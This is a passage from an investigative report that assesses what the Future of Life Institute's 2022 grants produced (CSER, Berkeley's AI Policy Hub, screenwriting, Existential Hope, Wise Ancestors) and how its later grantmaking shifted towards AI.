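The auditor concluded in June 2026 that the accounts were fair in all material respects, so they are strong evidence for the amounts, including the payments from Lightcone. The auditor gave no opinion on how well FLI's internal controls worked, and an audit of this kind does not assess whether FLI chose its grants well. The audit covers only 2025, so it can't show where the unidentified money from 2022 went.

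The notes to the accounts show that the organizations still work closely together. FLI's executive director sat on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. The foundation owed FLI $959,308 for staff and other costs FLI had paid on its behalf. FLI also disclosed $333,185 in consulting fees to one board member and $470,826 in payroll costs for one board member, without naming either. Donors other than Lightcone gave FLI a total of $36,821 that year.

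## What the recipients did, and whom FLI funded next

The clearest product of the five grants is the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trained 18 graduate students in three years. Cambridge got the director it wanted, but he left by the halfway point of a five-year post. The evidence for the other three recipients is mostly events and launches, and a search found no independent evaluation of any of the grants. FLI later gave further money to three of the five recipients, and its published grantmaking moved strongly towards AI.

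### Cambridge's director

Matthew Connelly was a historian at Columbia University, where he had co-directed a social science research centre for seven years. *New CSER Director*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions his consulting for the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and US Senate committees. He was to succeed an interim director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who planned to stay at CSER and spend more time on AI governance and safety research. FLI's funding for a director who was not an AI specialist may therefore have freed Ó hÉigeartaigh to do more work on AI.

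Connelly was director from 2023 to 2025, according to Columbia University's *Connelly, Matthew* page. He started in July 2023, so he served at most two and a half years. He has returned to Columbia, where he is vice-dean for AI initiatives. A search found no explanation for why he left early and no account of the money meant for the remaining years. Cambridge may have spent it on a successor, which would still fit FLI's description of the grant, or on something else.

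It is also unclear who runs the centre now. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists Jessica Bland as deputy director. But the page is out of date, because it also lists two researchers who were already on CSER's list of alumni in January 2025. CSER was still active in April 2026, when it was recruiting a research assistant or associate.

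FLI illustrates the director's work with CSER's achievements in 2022, including 24 publications, a conference on catastrophic risk and advice to the UN Secretary-General and several governments. None of this resulted from Connelly's directorship, because it all happened before he arrived. FLI does not link any particular publication to the grant. Evidence of his contribution would be work that CSER did between 2023 and 2025 and could not have done under an interim director. The centre had 18 full-time staff in January 2025, ten of them in research posts, but that number alone doesn't show what Connelly added.

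### Berkeley's 18 fellows

FLI supported the AI Policy Hub from its first year. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, launched the hub in March 2022. The first group had five doctoral students and one master's student, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*. Six doctoral students followed in 2023–24, five of them from electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*. The last group, six fellows in 2024–25, also included students of law, public policy and social welfare.

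That last group presented its research at a symposium in April 2025. CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* page describes the six projects:

- Syomantak Chaudhuri studied how people could set their own level of privacy when a system uses their data.
- Jaiden Fairoze worked on cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems.
- Mengyu Han looked for better ways to collect information about AI incidents.
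- Audrey Mitchell examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings.
- Ezinne Nwankwo developed guidance on data-driven tools in social services.
- Laura Pathak studied how to involve stakeholders in developing and using AI.

None of these topics is directly about existential risk, although better incident data and ways to verify provenance could help with severe risks as well as ordinary ones. At least for this group, the Hub was a general AI policy programme.

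The Hub's effect on policy is hard to establish. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* (2026) says the fellows "helped to embed technical defense into national policy" but names no law, regulation or agency, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

The fellowship appears to have ended. CITRIS's March 2026 account describes three groups of fellows and 11 faculty advisers in the past tense and does not mention a group for 2025–26. The timing fits FLI's funding, which consisted of $450,000 in 2022 and $600,000 in 2023, but neither organization has given a lack of money as the reason. The 18 fellows cannot all be credited to the 2022 grant. If FLI was the only funder, the programme cost about $58,000 per fellow, including staff, training and events.

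### Screenwriters and hopeful futures

FLI describes two public results from 2022 of the University of Southern California's programme for screenwriters. One was a live panel, "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", on the risks and benefits of AI and new visions of the future. "Slaughterbots" is a short film about autonomous weapons. Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, the director of FLI's Futures programme, attended.

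The other was the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition, which drew nearly 100 scripts. Oriana Schwindt won first prize for a pilot about a murder mystery in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania. FLI does not say whether anyone produced it. The entries show that writers were interested, but the grant was meant to influence audiences, who would see a script only if it were produced. The $170,000 may not have paid for any of the competition, so the entries are more clearly a result of the partnership than of the grant.

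There is even less evidence about the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope project, despite its $1 million grant. The project held a meetup with Impact Academy, and the Foresight Institute's page *Anders Sandberg, Risto Uuk, Haydn Belfield* lists speakers from both FLI and CSER, another FLI grantee. This is the kind of community-building FLI said it wanted, although the meetup brought together the project's own funder and a fellow grantee. The meetup is clearly not all that the grant paid for, but FLI has not published a full account.

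FLI evidently thought Existential Hope worth continuing. In 2023 it supported the project together with a programme called Tech Tree. In 2024 it paid Foresight to design a course and toolbox for worldbuilding, the practice of imagining a future society in detail. In 2025 it funded an expansion of Existential Hope, this time asking for "compelling, actionable visions" and wider international participation.

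### Wise Ancestors after its launch

FLI funded Wise Ancestors to launch a platform, which now exists. By 2024 FLI was making grants to Wise Ancestors under the organization's own name instead of through the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance. The organization was still operating in 2025, when its executive director appeared on FLI's podcast.

The platform's purpose is to "create, fund and complete" Conservation Challenges, so a launch is only the first step. Useful measures of progress would be the number of completed challenges, the species sequenced, the samples in storage and the benefits to the communities involved. A search found no completed challenges, though it may have missed some, and a project that requires community agreement, fieldwork and laboratory work can easily take years. Still, FLI has given Wise Ancestors about $1.39 million in three grants and has not published any of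 these measures.

### The missing evaluations

The closest thing to an outside assessment is *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence on policy that the University of Cambridge submitted to the UK's 2021 assessment of research. Expert panels grade such case studies, but the universities write them, and this one covers work CSER did before the 2022 grant. It is evidence that CSER was already an established centre when FLI chose it.

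Recipients' reports, even if completely accurate, can cover only what happened, and measuring a grant's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it. The Berkeley fellows, for example, were already graduate students with research of their own, so they would probably have written some of the same papers without the Hub. An evaluator could compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but would need the Hub's records.

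FLI's claim that CSER could not have recruited its director without FLI may well be true, but FLI has an interest in the grant looking successful, and it does not say whether CSER had approached other funders. Also, if CSER had already set aside money for a director, the grant would have freed that money for something else, and its real effect would be whatever CSER did with the freed money.

Reports of output can also understate a grant's effect. A fellowship may matter most through the jobs its fellows hold ten years later, and stored genetic samples may be useful only after a species has declined. The case for crediting FLI is strongest at Berkeley and Wise Ancestors, because FLI funded both projects at or near their start. It is weakest for the screenwriting programme, which already had its own staff and audience.

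### Who received more money

FLI funded Foresight, Berkeley and Wise Ancestors again, but its published lists show only part of this. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $600,000 for Berkeley's AI Policy Hub and $290,000 for Foresight. None of the six grants in FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) went to the five 2022 recipients. Yet FLI's 2024 tax return, as reproduced on Grantable, includes $247,000 for Foresight and $169,000 for Wise Ancestors. FLI's *2025 Grants* page lists Foresight again, without an amount.

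Foresight is therefore the most consistent recipient, with at least $1.54 million from 2022 to 2024 and another grant in 2025. Cambridge's CSER and the screenwriting programme do not reappear on the published lists or among the direct grants in the 2024 return, though they could have received money through an intermediary.

Repeat funding is weak evidence of success. A funder that renews a grant has usually seen some results, but it may also renew because it knows the people or does not want a project to collapse. For example, Aguirre, who runs FLI, helped conceive Wise Ancestors. And Berkeley, whose output is the easiest to count, does not appear in the published lists after 2023.

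### The move towards AI

AI work received at least 80% of the published money in 2023, compared with 12% in 2022. Like the 12% figure, the table counts only grants entirely for work on AI, and deciding which grants qualify is again a matter of judgement. The last column comes from FLI's accounts, with the 2023 and 2024 figures taken from *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

| Year | Published grants | Published total | Grants entirely for AI | AI share of published total | All grants to charities |
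|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | $3,733,685 | 1 | 12% | $372.7 million |
| 2023 | 16 | $8,588,000 | 12 | 80% | $9.2 million |
| 2024 | 6 | $4,153,724 | 5 | 93% | $7.3 million |
| 2025 | 8 | Not given | 7 | Unknown | $26.7 million |

The share also rose, from 43% in 2022 to 97% in 2023, when organizations that cover AI among other subjects are included. This adds three grants to the 2023 count, which went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and the Oxford China Policy Lab.

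In 2023, FLI also funded technical research on AI safety, which none of its 2022 grants had paid for. Five grants for this work totaled $4.6 million, more than half of the year's total. The largest, $1,858,000, went to FAR AI, which supports safety research too large for universities and too unprofitable for companies. The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The other three grants went to Redwood Research, the research lab Ought, and a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

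The change may be partly due to outside recommenders, whose advice FLI began using in 2023 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At least one of the 16 published grants, $162,000 for the forecasting group AI Impacts, came through one of the fund's rounds, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*. AI had also become far more prominent. FLI's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced systems gathered over 33,000 signatures.

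Much less technical research appears in the next two lists. In 2024, two organizations received 81% of the money in the published grants: the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for general support, and the Federation of American Scientists, for a project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biotechnology and other global risks. FLI also funded youth advocacy, journalism, economic research and a leadership project by The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

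Many of the 2025 grants were for reaching the public. They included an investigation of the AI industry, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project and digital content from HITRECORD, a film and television company. FLI was still paying for storytelling, as it had in California, but the subject was now AI safety. The theme of its own contests also changed, from hopeful visions of 2045 in 2022 to the dangers of superintelligence in 2024, when the short film *Writing Doom* won the $20,000 grand prize.

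Buterin's complaint that FLI had turned from a broad agenda to AI advocacy fits the 2024 and 2025 lists better than the 2023 list. It also fits FLI's spending on its policy and advocacy programme, which grew from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024. However, these lists do not cover everything FLI funded. FLI's *2024 Grants* page notes that many awards came through calls for proposals, which FLI publishes separately. Some of these awards also concerned AI, including ten grants of $15,000 for research on how it might affect poverty, health, energy and climate change.

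FLI also made grants unrelated to AI. It committed millions of dollars over three years to research on the effects of nuclear war, and its overview of grant programmes lists ten such grants. About 16% of the $6.3 million in direct grants on its 2024 return went to nuclear war research, Foresight's worldbuilding course and Wise Ancestors, so AI's share of that money was lower than the 93% in the published list. The number of new fellows in AI existential safety fell from nine in 2022 to four in each of the next two years.

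The published totals also don't always match what FLI paid. In 2024, for example, FLI listed $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists but reported $750,000 on its tax return, probably because the project ran for 18 months. The published totals are equivalent to 1% of FLI's grants to charities in 2022, 93% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. The high share of AI work in 2023 is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the increase is not, because nearly half of the 2022 money went to recipients nobody has identified.
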